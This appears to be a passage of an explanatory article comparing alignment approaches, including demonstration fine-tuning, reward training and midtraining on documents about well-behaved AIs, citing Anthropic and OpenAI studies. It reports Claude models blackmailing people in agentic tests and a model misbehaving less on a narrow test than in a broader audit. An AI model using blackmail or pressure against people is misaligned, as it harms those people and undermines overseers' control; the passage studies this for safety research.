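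These results are impressive for next-token prediction, but they don't show that rewards are unnecessary. The demonstrations were written by Claude, which had already been trained with rewards. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it was faster to experiment with, and they report similar effects when they used the same prompts with suitable rewards. They also say their methods are "not a replacement for good RL training".

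In one experiment, training on ordinary documents, including discussions of the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which improved the models further.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the documents that Tice and colleagues had written about AIs making good choices, and another copy on documents about bad choices. Both then received SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. The copy trained on good choices still did better on questions like those in the documents. The two copies did about equally well on most tests with realistic conversations, and neither differed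 significantly from a model trained without the documents on tasks where the model acted as an agent. Further reinforcement learning affected the results of these tests more than the documents did.

The two companies used different documents. Anthropic's later rewards also reinforced the behaviour its documents described, while OpenAI's later rewards were for other skills. Either difference could explain why the benefit lasted in one case and faded in the other. Demonstrations can also generalise poorly. When Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on situations much like their test, it misbehaved less on the test but no less in a broader audit.

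Safety behaviour learned from rewards can also fail to carry over to situations unlike those in training. Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of Claude 4's blackmail to this, because nearly all of the model's safety training, most of it RLHF, consisted of ordinary chats. When the model had tools and a goal instead of a user to talk to, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories.
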